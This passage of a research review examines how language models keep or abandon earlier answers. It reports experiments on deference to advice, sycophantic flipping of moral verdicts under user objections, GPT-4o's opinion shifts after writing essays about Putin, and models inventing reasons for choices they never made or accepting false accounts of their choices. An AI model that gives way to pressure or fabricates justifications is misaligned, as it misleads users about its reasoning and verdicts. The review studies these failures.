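The main test used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. The first prompt is a two-choice question, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and the model replies "a" or "b". The second prompt repeats this exchange and adds advice from another model whose stated accuracy is between 50 and 100%. The adviser agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or has its answer blanked out. The prompt then gives Gemma the option to change its answer.

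The second prompt included Gemma's first answer in half of the runs and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Since a model retains nothing between requests, the replacement erased the first answer completely, which is impossible with a person. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy freely. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

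Gemma's second answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with its first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When Gemma could see its first answer, it never switched if the adviser agreed or gave no answer. With its first answer hidden, it almost never switched after agreement, so the 32.5% average implies that it switched about 12% of the time when it had no advice. Those switches without advice are noise from sampling and from the altered prompt.

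### Comparing the model with an ideal reasoner

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how confident Gemma was in its first answer before and after the advice. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the logits for the two answers, the confidence in "a" is

$$p_a = \frac{e^{x_a/\tau}}{e^{x_a/\tau} + e^{x_b/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ corrects for overconfidence. The researchers set it to 3.3 using 40,000 separate questions, so that Gemma would be right about 80% of the time when its confidence was 80%. This correction lowers a confidence of 98% to 77%.

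Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points on average. The answer contained no new evidence, since Gemma had produced it from the same question. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, Gemma's confidence stayed almost exactly at the correct level.

To judge the response to advice, the researchers compared it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the model has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability $r$ disagrees, the new confidence should be

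$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}.$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When Gemma's answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence fell by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In the example, a drop that large would take its confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only 1.095 times the ideal amount.

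The clearest case is the adviser with 50% accuracy, which an ideal reasoner would ignore because it is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, it usually switched unless its confidence was above 92% and 96%, respectively. Sampling noise can't explain this, because a model with 77% confidence after the correction would pick the other option only about 2% of the time.

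Part of the overreaction may come from the setup. People rarely mention a contrary answer and offer a chance to change for no reason, so a model could take the prompt as a hint that its answer was wrong. The researchers applied Bayes' rule using only the stated accuracy, so their calculation leaves out any such hint. They suggest that training on human feedback may have made the models too deferential, but they didn't test this.

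### How a model can be stubborn and easily swayed

The same two tendencies appeared in larger models. The last three columns of the table give the average gap between the model's confidence in its first answer and the ideal confidence, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points too confident. OpenAI does not expose the logits of o1-preview, so the researchers could not calculate its gaps.

| Model | Switched after contrary advice, answer hidden | Same, answer visible | Gap: no advice, visible | Gap: contrary advice, hidden | Gap: contrary advice, visible |
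|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.14 | −0.34 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – | – |

A model can show both faults because they have separate causes with opposite effects. Seeing its first answer makes the model too confident in it, and contrary advice makes it too doubtful. Without contrary advice, only the first effect operates, and the model seems to hold firmly to its answer. When given no advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time if that answer was hidden and 0.7% if it was visible. When the model receives contrary advice, the result depends on which effect is stronger. In GPT-4o, contrary advice outweighed the visible answer. In Gemma 3 27B, the two errors cancelled almost exactly, so its confidence looked ideal even though both errors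 were present.

If moral verdicts work the same way, a model that is asked again without any objection will repeat its verdict, even on a close case where a new conversation might have produced the opposite one. This repetition is weak evidence that the model has a settled view. If the user says only that the verdict is wrong, the model will often reverse it. This tendency to give way may also help explain why the advice in the charity case followed the later reason, although the model had already replied to the earlier one.

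### What keeps the first answer in place

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for why a model tends to keep an answer it can see. One is that the model copies the answer without rereading the question. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and inserted the wrong answer as if Gemma had given it. Gemma changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible. This rules out blind copying when Gemma knows the answer, as it always did here, but it might still copy when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

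Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. To put all the relevant information in the context, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still switched much less often when its first answer was visible (17.2% of the time, compared with 33.2% when it was not).

Finally, they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma was then no more likely to keep the answer when it could see it. It switched 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the model sticks to an answer because it is its own, which would make this a case of commitment, although the new wording also gave Gemma a reason to doubt the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident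 in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for six newer open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

### An early judgment of guilt

An earlier answer can also matter when new evidence arrives between the two questions. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified real criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order. The model rated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions it gave a rating only at the end, and in the other half it also gave one after the first part. This is still a factual question about whether the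 defendant did it, not a judgment of how wrong it was.

Each model went through 720 separate conversations, to match the 715 final ratings from people. The table shows the average final rating.

| | Exonerating evidence last: one rating → two ratings | Incriminating evidence last: one rating → two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 → 4.00 | 5.38 → 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 → 4.24 | 4.77 → 6.04 |
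| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 → 4.75 | 5.02 → 5.35 |

People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, which is the recency effect again. The early rating widened that gap from 0.84 to 1.77 points in people, from 1.23 to 1.80 in GPT-4o, and from 0.23 to 0.60 in GPT-5.2.

Asking GPT-4o for an early rating after exonerating evidence raised its final guilt rating by 1.27 points, whereas a model that stuck to its first answer would have given a lower final rating. In people, an early rating pushed the final one away from the first evidence in both orders. GPT-4o instead rated guilt higher whenever it had given an early rating, whichever evidence came first. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias and don't know what causes it. GPT-5.2 showed a similar but much smaller effect, and only when the incriminating evidence came last. Its averages are rough because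 ratings vary far more between cases than between conditions, and random assignment did not balance the cases exactly. The effect was still statistically clear after adjustment for the case.

The design has no condition in which the model answers an unrelated question halfway through, so any extra exchange might have the same effect as judging guilt early. Tennant and colleagues found that splitting the reasons across two messages was enough to change a model's advice.

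Three changes to the instructions did not reliably help. They told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be prepared to justify its rating from details of the case. For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully narrowed the order gap by 0.32 points, and none of the three changed the effect of the early rating. For GPT-5.2, the instruction about justification widened the order gap by 0.39 points, and both it and the legal persona increased the effect of the early rating. However, the models could not write out the careful reasoning that the prompts requested. The researchers had them reply with only a number because written reasoning would have added another intermediate step.

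### Asking again about a moral verdict

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to repeating Kumaran and colleagues' test with moral questions. Huang and Zhang gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Each model judged each story 21 times in separate conversations, which shows how consistent its verdicts were. They then replayed one of these conversations and asked for a final verdict, with or without an objection from the user.

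When no one objected, the models mostly repeated their earlier answers. The most informative cases are those where a model had first given the verdict it usually rejects. The researchers calculated that a second answer unaffected by the first would return to the usual verdict 79% of the time. With the unusual verdict in the context, the models did so only about 33% of the time. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models tend to keep their answers, although the comparison here is with a calculated rate rather than a run in which the answer was hidden.

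The effect of an objection depended heavily on its wording. When the user claimed to be "fairly confident" that the opposite verdict was right, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without the objection, and Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 points more often. When the user said only "I don't think your answer is right", the increases were 4.7 and 4.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 2.9 points for the opposing opinion and 15.2 for the bare objection. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. A model that keeps its verdict after a bare objection may therefore still change it when the user states an opposing view.

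Some newer models rarely changed their verdicts. Claude Opus 5 kept its verdicts under both lines, even on close cases, and GPT-6 Astra changed its first verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays. So hypersensitivity to objections is not inevitable, but Claude Sonnet 5's strong response suggests that it does not simply fade in newer models. Most of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, so the results may not carry over to longer deliberation.

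Models changed their verdicts much more easily in close cases. Opposing opinions had effects about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own 21 verdicts were fairly divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. But models could still reverse a unanimous verdict. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 runs and again when asked for a final verdict without an objection. When the user said they were fairly confident that it was wrong, the model called it wrong.

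Some changes of answer that look like giving in to the user are returns to the model's usual view. When a user objected to an unusual verdict, most of the models went back to their usual one in many cases, almost regardless of what the user said. Counting every change as giving in therefore overstates how easily users can lead a model away from its usual view.

Explaining a verdict did little to protect it when the user disagreed. Huang and Zhang replaced the model's reply with either a bare verdict or the same verdict plus an explanation that the model had written. Without an objection, the explanation made the model more likely to keep its verdict. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the explanation reduced the extra flips by only 3.1 points on average.

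On factual questions, changing an answer can be an improvement. Huang and Zhang also asked six models to track a short arithmetic program, where each answer is right or wrong. After an objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and most of those replies ended on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any new work. Both behaviors could produce the same flip rate, and moral dilemmas have no answer key to help tell them apart.

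### Does confidence protect moral verdicts less?

Some evidence suggests that models' moral answers are easier to overturn than their factual ones, even when the model is confident. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, two-option factual and moral questions, then asked again with an added line claiming that experts or most people favored one answer. The second prompt did not include the model's first answer, so the study measures how easily a model is led rather than how firmly it keeps an answer.

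On factual questions, strong versions of these lines corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and spoiled 31.8% of right ones. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% and spoiled 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions, but these nearly equal rates are weak evidence of how models weigh pressure. The models' unprompted moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its "right" and "wrong" answers are both random samples of its views, and pressure should flip them equally often.

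Kim and Flanigan found that when a model gave its first answer a probability above 90%, misleading pressure overturned 19.3% of the factual answers and 41.2% of the moral ones. This seems to conflict with Huang and Zhang's finding that settled verdicts are harder to overturn, but the two studies measure certainty differently. Kim and Flanigan used the probability of a single letter, which may reflect a habit of choosing "A" or "B", while Huang and Zhang counted verdicts across repeated replies in the model's own words.

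*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) also found that models changed their answers in response to counterarguments more readily on moral disputes and professional law than on mathematics. The questions came from MMLU, a knowledge test in which every question has a correct answer, so the result concerns knowledge of these subjects more than value judgments.

### The size and source of the disagreement

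How far a model moves also depends on how far the opposing view is from its own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models place themselves on a seven-point scale between the two sides of 78 moral dilemmas. They then reminded each model of its answer and gave it an argument for a position on the other side. The models closed 30 to 50% of the gap when that position was at most two points from their own, and only 7 to 24% when it was four or more points away. In 157 trials with gaps of four to six points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never shifted any probability to the position the argument supported.

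A model can be six points from another position only if its own answer is at one end of the scale, so the effect of distance is hard to separate from that of conviction. Wang and Koch adjusted for how extreme and how confident the starting answer was. Greater distance still went with less movement in seven of the eight models, and the relationship was significant in five. They found no such pattern in three of the four models they tested on 17 factual questions. A user who wants to change a model's moral verdict may therefore do better to argue for a moderate shift than for the opposite extreme.

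Models can differ widely in how often they change their first answer when debating another model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 contested Reddit stories. Each model first gave a verdict independently. If the two disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and could revise its own, for up to four rounds. When GPT-4.1 debated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of the stories and Claude changed its own in 28.2%. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 0.6% for GPT-4.1 and 41.2% for Gemini.

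These percentages include the many stories on which the models agreed immediately. When they disagreed at first, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in about 9% of its debates with Claude and 1% of those with Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 83% and Gemini in 89%. Not all of these changes led to agreement. GPT-4.1 and Claude resolved only about 72% of their disagreements, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 63%. The instructions told the models to change a verdict if necessary, but not merely to reach agreement, and GPT-4.1 may have followed the second part more strictly than Claude and Gemini did.

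GPT-4.1 almost never abandoned a verdict it had given, but it was easily influenced when it had not yet given one. In another version of the experiment, the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 was among the most conforming models in this version, and Claude conformed less. The first view stated in the conversation therefore had a large advantage with GPT-4.1, whether it was the model's own or its opponent's.

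## Is keeping an earlier answer a commitment, or only a response to the text in view?

Suppose a model advises the charity shopper to buy the cheap supplies, then repeats its advice when the shopper asks again. It may do so because text favoring one side makes more text on that side likely, whoever wrote it. If so, the earlier advice has the same kind of effect as a newspaper clipping that favors the cheap supplies.

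Another explanation is speaker inference. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model plays a character, then its earlier answers are evidence of who that character is. Advice to buy the goods suggests someone who cares more about the event than about sweatshops, and the model would keep answering as that person would.

The remaining possibility is commitment, in which the model gives the advice extra weight because the advice is its own. The table shows how the earlier answer's influence should change under each explanation when an experimenter alters the conversation.

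| Change to the conversation | Text continuation | Speaker inference | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the answer to someone else | same pull | weaker | weaker |
| Insert the answer instead of letting the model produce it | same pull | same pull | weaker, if the model can tell |
| Present the answer as freely chosen instead of ordered | same pull | stronger | stronger |
| Delete the answer and ask again | no pull | no pull | no pull |

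Deleting the earlier answer measures how much it influenced the later one, but not why, because all three explanations predict the same result. Speaker inference and commitment make different predictions only for inserted answers, so they are hard to tell apart.

### Crediting the answer to someone else

Gemma 3 12B stopped favoring its first answer when Kumaran and colleagues attributed that answer to another model. This is evidence against text continuation alone as the explanation. But it doesn't favor commitment over speaker inference, because another model's answer is also weak evidence of what this speaker thinks.

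In some tasks, telling a model that it wrote a text makes no difference to how it treats the text. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku received a draft and corrections known to be good. The prompts differed only in one sentence, which called the text either "a draft you wrote" or a draft by another AI model. The models accepted 44.3% of the corrections to their "own" drafts and 43.5% of the corrections to drafts attributed to another model. In two further experiments, the model had actually written the draft earlier in the conversation, and it rejected good corrections no more often than a fresh copy of the model did.

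The drafts had to follow explicit instructions, so a model could check whether a correction was good and had little need for cues about authorship. Authorship might matter more in close moral cases, where a model is unsure in a similar way to how Gemma was often unsure about latitudes.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested a matter of opinion, using an experiment borrowed from classic research on people. People tend to move toward a view after writing an essay in its favor, even if they disagreed with it beforehand. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, acting against their own views makes people uncomfortable, and they relieve the discomfort by changing those views. The theory predicts a larger change in people who think they chose to write the essay, since those who were ordered to write it can explain their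 behavior by the order.

Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations with GPT-4o in the ChatGPT web interface in October 2024, with the memory feature off. GPT-4o wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, a negative one in 50, and an essay about the normal distribution in the other 50. The researchers then said the next task was unrelated and told GPT-4o to disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge. It rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales.

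Lehr and colleagues combined the ratings into one standardized score, where 0 is the average conversation and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score averaged 1.04 after positive essays, 0.00 after essays on the normal distribution and −1.03 after negative ones.

Study 2 also tested the effect of choice, with 900 conversations split evenly among six conditions. In half of the conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind, so the other would be more useful. In the other half, they told it which kind to write.

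| Average score for Putin | Positive essay | Normal distribution | Negative essay | Gap, positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.91 | 1.76 |
| Offered a choice | 1.24 | 0.01 | −1.08 | 2.32 |

The researchers express the gap as Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within a condition:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{positive}} - M_{\text{negative}}}{s}.$$

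The effect size $d$ was 3.2 when the researchers ordered the essay and 4.2 when they offered a choice. They call these effects enormous by the standards of research on people, but the comparison is misleading because the standard deviation $s$ measures variation between people in a human study and variation between runs of one model here. If a model answers almost identically every time, even a modest shift produces a huge $d$.

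The comparison between the two rows of the table doesn't have this problem. Offering a choice widened the gap by about a third. It strengthened the effects of positive and negative essays about equally, by 0.29 and 0.27, each measured against the normal-distribution essays in the same row.

But three quarters of the gap was already there when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write, where the theory predicts little change. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from what they call a context window effect, in which positive text about Putin leads to more positive text about Putin. They argue that this effect would be the same with or without a choice. To check whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for the ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. In Harvard Gazette's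 *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), Banaji, one of the researchers, said that a machine "should not care" whether it was following instructions or choosing freely, but that GPT did.

### The exchange with Cummins and colleagues

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study and then a critical letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. In it, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object that an explanation based on context doesn't compete with the one Lehr and colleagues prefer, because everything a model writes depends on its context, including anything that looks like a self. Small changes in formatting or wording can alter a model's output greatly, and the sentence about choice may be one more such change.

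The researchers also repeated Study 1 three times with a new variation, in which the user's message supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. They ran it once in the chat interface, once through OpenAI's API, and once with the whole exchange in a single message that tagged the essay as the model's or the user's. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted toward the essay's position every time, even when GPT-4o hadn't written it. This is strong evidence that the shift doesn't depend on the model having written the essay.

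In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism. In the original article, they described mimicry of human dissonance and said that the results do not indicate sentience. The reply also presents new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter. Their best argument, which does not depend on these data, is that the letter repeated only Study 1, in which every conversation offered a choice. The letter's experiments show that an essay shifts the ratings regardless of who wrote it, which Lehr and colleagues had partly conceded, but they do not test the extra effect of choice.

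Speaker inference can account for that extra effect without a self. Suppose that 20% of possible speakers admire Putin. If everyone obeys an order to write a positive essay, the essay reveals nothing about the writer, and the chance that the writer is an admirer stays at 20%. Now suppose that writers can choose, and that 90% of admirers but only 30% of the others agree to write it. The chance rises to

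$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 43\%.$$

Anyone trying to infer a writer's opinion from a conversation should consider whether the writer had a choice. Language models are pre-trained to predict what writers will say next, so taking this into account should improve their predictions.

If speaker inference were the only explanation, an ordered essay should have no effect, yet it had a large one. Text continuation would have to explain that effect. Speaker inference and text continuation together fit everything in the table, but so do commitment and text continuation. One useful test would be to tell GPT-4o that a stranger wrote the same essay, either by choice or under orders, and then ask what the stranger thinks of Putin. If its guesses about the stranger shifted as much as its own ratings did, speaker inference would be enough. The essays should also stay fixed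 while the instructions vary. Lehr and colleagues' two sets of instructions differed in more than the choice, because only one gave the researchers' reason for wanting a particular kind of essay.

The human evidence for the effect of choice has also weakened. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that laboratories repeated the essay experiment, with students arguing for a tuition increase. Writing the essay shifted attitudes, but students who had a choice shifted no more than students who had none. GPT-4o therefore showed an effect that these students did not. It may have learned the effect from psychology texts that describe it, or from ordinary reasoning about what an essay reveals, but it is less likely to have picked it up from human behavior that doesn't show it.

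### Can a model tell its own words from inserted ones?

A model can commit to an earlier answer only if something in it distinguishes its own words from other people's. Cummins and colleagues deny that GPT-4o meaningfully makes this distinction. Other post-trained models do make it, at least in a limited sense.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then had each model process all five sets of answers. At each token they measured the entropy of the model's prediction, which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Every model was more certain when processing its own answers than any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. The difference was also absent in chat models with about 2 billion parameters, and reached 0.1 to 0.4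 nats (the unit of entropy) at about 70 billion. An 86–14 split between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.4 nats.

A model that becomes more certain after its own text will tend to repeat its own verdicts, whether or not it is attached to them. Part of the effect seems to come from predictability, because models become more certain of the next word after a predictable one, and a model's own words are usually predictable to it. G. and Lindsey leave open how the model distinguishes its own text from other text. It could recognize its own style or compare the text with an earlier plan.

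Llama also showed signs of speaker inference. After being instructed to write as a pirate, a scientist or another character, it was most certain about the text when it read it in the same role. It was more certain still when it both wrote and read as the ordinary Assistant. The model therefore responds both to whether it wrote the text and to whether the text fits the character it is playing.

A more direct test is to ask a model whether it meant what it said. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. But when the researchers also planted the internal pattern for that word in the model's processing of the sentence, before the word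 appeared, Claude Opus 4.1 often claimed that it had meant the word and invented a reason. Planting the pattern for a different word, or planting the right one after the forced reply, didn't have this effect.

Opus 4.1 seems to compare a word in its turn with something it computed earlier, and a false match can fool it. This complicates every experiment that inserts answers, including those of Armstrong and Kang. An inserted answer may influence the model less than one it produced itself, if the model has a way to notice the difference. G. and Lindsey warn that a model continuing inserted text is in an unfamiliar state, so its behavior may not be natural. The problem is probably small for close moral cases, because the model might have given either "wrong" or "acceptable" as its verdict, whereas it would almost never have said "bread".

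In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) misreported models' choices to them. Fifteen models each compared two AI replies, picked the better one and gave reasons. The user then calmly thanked the model for preferring the other reply and asked what made it stronger. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0%. In one case DeepSeek-V3 also reversed its reasons, first calling a reply "unhelpful and repetitive" and then praising the same reply as focused and clear.

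In another version, the model's first turn contained only the label of its choice, without reasons. Acceptance of the false report rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught the error nearly every time. The label recorded the same choice as before, so commitment to the choice itself should have been just as strong. In the models that accepted the false report more often, keeping an earlier answer seems to depend on how much text supports it. Models also accepted the false report more readily when their first preference was weak.

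People did worse than any of the models on Wu's version for human annotators, missing 91% of 200 swaps. But unlike the models, the annotators no longer had a record of their choice in front of them.

### Explaining a choice that never happened

A model that says "I chose 7 earlier, because it felt lucky" may not have chosen 7 earlier. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows that such claims can be false in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later the model had to reveal its choice.

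A model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed, and the text up to "DONE" was the same in every run. The state was therefore the same too, and could not contain a 7 in one game and a 3 in another. Yet when asked, the models named an option, and their answers were spread over all ten. The choice was made only when the software sampled the answer to the final question.

Shkolnikov then put a choice in the text, with the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8". The models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When asked for the value at that index instead of the index itself, both models got it right in all 160 cases. If the software sampled a choice and left it in the conversation, the models kept it in about 99% of continuations, and their explanations matched whichever choice had been sampled. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason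 in advance, the models gave that reason, so they could also report a real one.

When a model explains a moral verdict, such as why it told the shopper to buy the supplies, it may be composing a justification for a sentence already in its context. On a close case, a different sample could have produced the opposite advice, and the model would presumably have justified that too. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the reasons came before the verdict.

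Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove the general limit in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman, and the clues so far fit both "lake" and "cake". If the player asks whether the word contains an L, the host must say yes if its word is "lake" and no if it is "cake". But the visible conversation is identical in the two cases, so the model gives the same probability of "yes" and can't be right in both. To test this, the researchers split a game into several copies. In one they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was each of several alternatives that also fit the clues. Standard chat models confirmed more than one word, or denied the word they had revealed. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all failed as hosts in their ordinary chat interfaces.

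The proof works only if the secret varies from game to game. A model that always picked "lake" could host without any memory, because it would pick "lake" again on every turn. G. and Lindsey found something similar in post-trained models, which often settle on a topic before writing the first word. Asked 50 times to think of a food and explain its interest, such a model picks the same food far more often than its base version does. A settled moral view can work the same way. The model's weights produce the same verdict in every conversation, so deleting the earlier answer changes nothing. Only verdicts that could have gone either way depend on the earlier text to stay the same.

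Baldelli and colleagues restored consistency by giving the model private notes that it could read on later turns. Models that keep their hidden reasoning between turns, as Anthropic's recent ones do by default, already have such notes. They can make a secret choice and stick to it because the choice is in text that the user doesn't see.

Psychologists have similarly asked whether choosing something makes people like it more or only reveals what they already liked. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two with similar ratings, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* recounts an objection by Chen and Risen that this can happen even if choosing changes nothing. Ratings are noisy, so someone who rated two items the same may really prefer one, and will tend both to choose it and to rate it higher the next time.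 The paper's own study used a method that avoids this problem and still found that choices changed how much people valued the items.

The effect of an earlier answer is easier to isolate in language models than in people. Two runs of the same prompt start from essentially the same state, so if the model advises buying in one run and advises against it in the other, the split does not reflect a hidden difference in preference. Any systematic difference in the later answers must come from the first answers. When researchers pool many questions, however, existing preferences can also explain why earlier and later answers agree, because a model answers "yes" more often where it already leans toward "yes". Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing runs with the earlier answer shown and hidden.

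### When keeping an answer is reasonable

A judge has reasons to follow precedent even if the earlier decision was slightly wrong. People have made plans that rely on it, and similar cases deserve similar treatment. Both reasons can apply to a model's advice. If a shopper has already ordered supplies based on that advice, reversing it without new facts does more harm than good. And if a model has said it was wrong to read a partner's messages, a user can fairly expect it to judge a friend who did the same thing the same way, or to explain a relevant difference.

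When courts follow precedent, outcomes depend partly on which case came first. Courts accept this because it makes the law more predictable, and they can overrule a decision that turns out badly. Bessis and colleagues state the opposite ideal for questions of fact, where the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. There is less reason to treat a model's earlier reply as precedent, because nobody outside the conversation relied on it, and on a close case it may have resulted from random sampling.

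Some tasks depend on consistency. Baldelli and colleagues also tested models as simulated patients for medical students, who practice diagnosis by asking about symptoms. If the patient's disease changes between questions, the exercise is worthless, and the student may never notice.

Consistency is harder to defend when the earlier answer starts to count as evidence for itself. Let $H$ be a claim, $E$ the facts in the conversation and $V$ the model's earlier verdict on $H$. If the model reached $V$ from $E$ alone, apart from chance, then

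$$P(H \mid E, V) = P(H \mid E),$$

so seeing the verdict should leave its confidence where it was. Gemma's confidence in its answers about latitudes instead rose. The equation has an important exception. If the model reached $V$ through long reasoning that the software then discarded, a quick second look at $E$ may be less reliable than $V$, and the model does well to defer to its earlier answer. How much weight an earlier answer deserves depends on how much more work went into it than into the new one.

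Keeping a decision also differs from becoming more confident in it. A person who can't decide between two restaurants may sensibly pick one and stop deliberating, without concluding that the other was worse. Similarly, a model could repeat its advice on a closely balanced moral question while saying that the case was close. If it instead repeats its verdict with more confidence and no new reason, it is merely persisting.

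GPT-4o's ratings of Putin look like mere persistence. GPT-4o was told to set the essay aside, and the essay contained only what it had written from its own knowledge. Writing out arguments might improve a judgment, but positive and negative essays moved the ratings in opposite directions, so at least one kind of essay made them worse.

### Which explanation fits which models

The best-supported explanation is that models continue the text in view. The clearest case is GPT-4o, whose opinion of Putin shifted to match an essay it had not written. Text continuation can't fully explain the behavior of Gemma 3 12B, or of the six newer open-weight models that trusted their own answers more than identical answers from a user, but the evidence on those models comes only from factual questions.

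No experiment so far clearly requires commitment to explain its results. Speaker inference can explain why labels matter and why GPT-4o responded to an offer of choice, and it fits the way Llama responds to matching characters. Commitment remains possible because large post-trained models do distinguish their own text from other text, and a preference for their own earlier answers could depend on that distinction. Researchers could test for commitment directly by collecting a model's verdicts on close moral cases and replaying each conversation in two versions. One would keep the model's verdict, and the other would contain the same verdict in the model's turn after an internal edit that makes it seem foreign to the model, as in the "bread" experiment. Speaker inference predicts no difference between the versions.

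Almost no work of this kind exists for the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 rarely gave up a moral verdict when Huang and Zhang's simulated users objected, but a settled view, speaker inference or commitment would each produce that result. Attributing the verdict to another model would be an easy first step toward distinguishing these explanations.

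## Do models favour their own earlier output when they judge it?

If a model gives an earlier answer extra weight because the answer is its own, it might also overrate its own work when grading. Researchers have studied grading much more than commitment to earlier answers, because they now routinely use language models to grade other models' output. The grader, called a judge model, picks the better of two answers to the same question or scores a single answer. The judge may have written some of these answers itself in a separate conversation. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others.

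A model judging its own earlier answer doesn't remember writing it, so it can favour the answer only because of something it reads. The answer may be in the model's own style, the prompt may label it as the model's work, or the answer may reach the verdict the model would reach anyway. Only the last of these would bear directly on the model's values, and it is the least studied.

### When a model picks its own answer

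A model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own output more, and much of this preference was justified because their answers were better.

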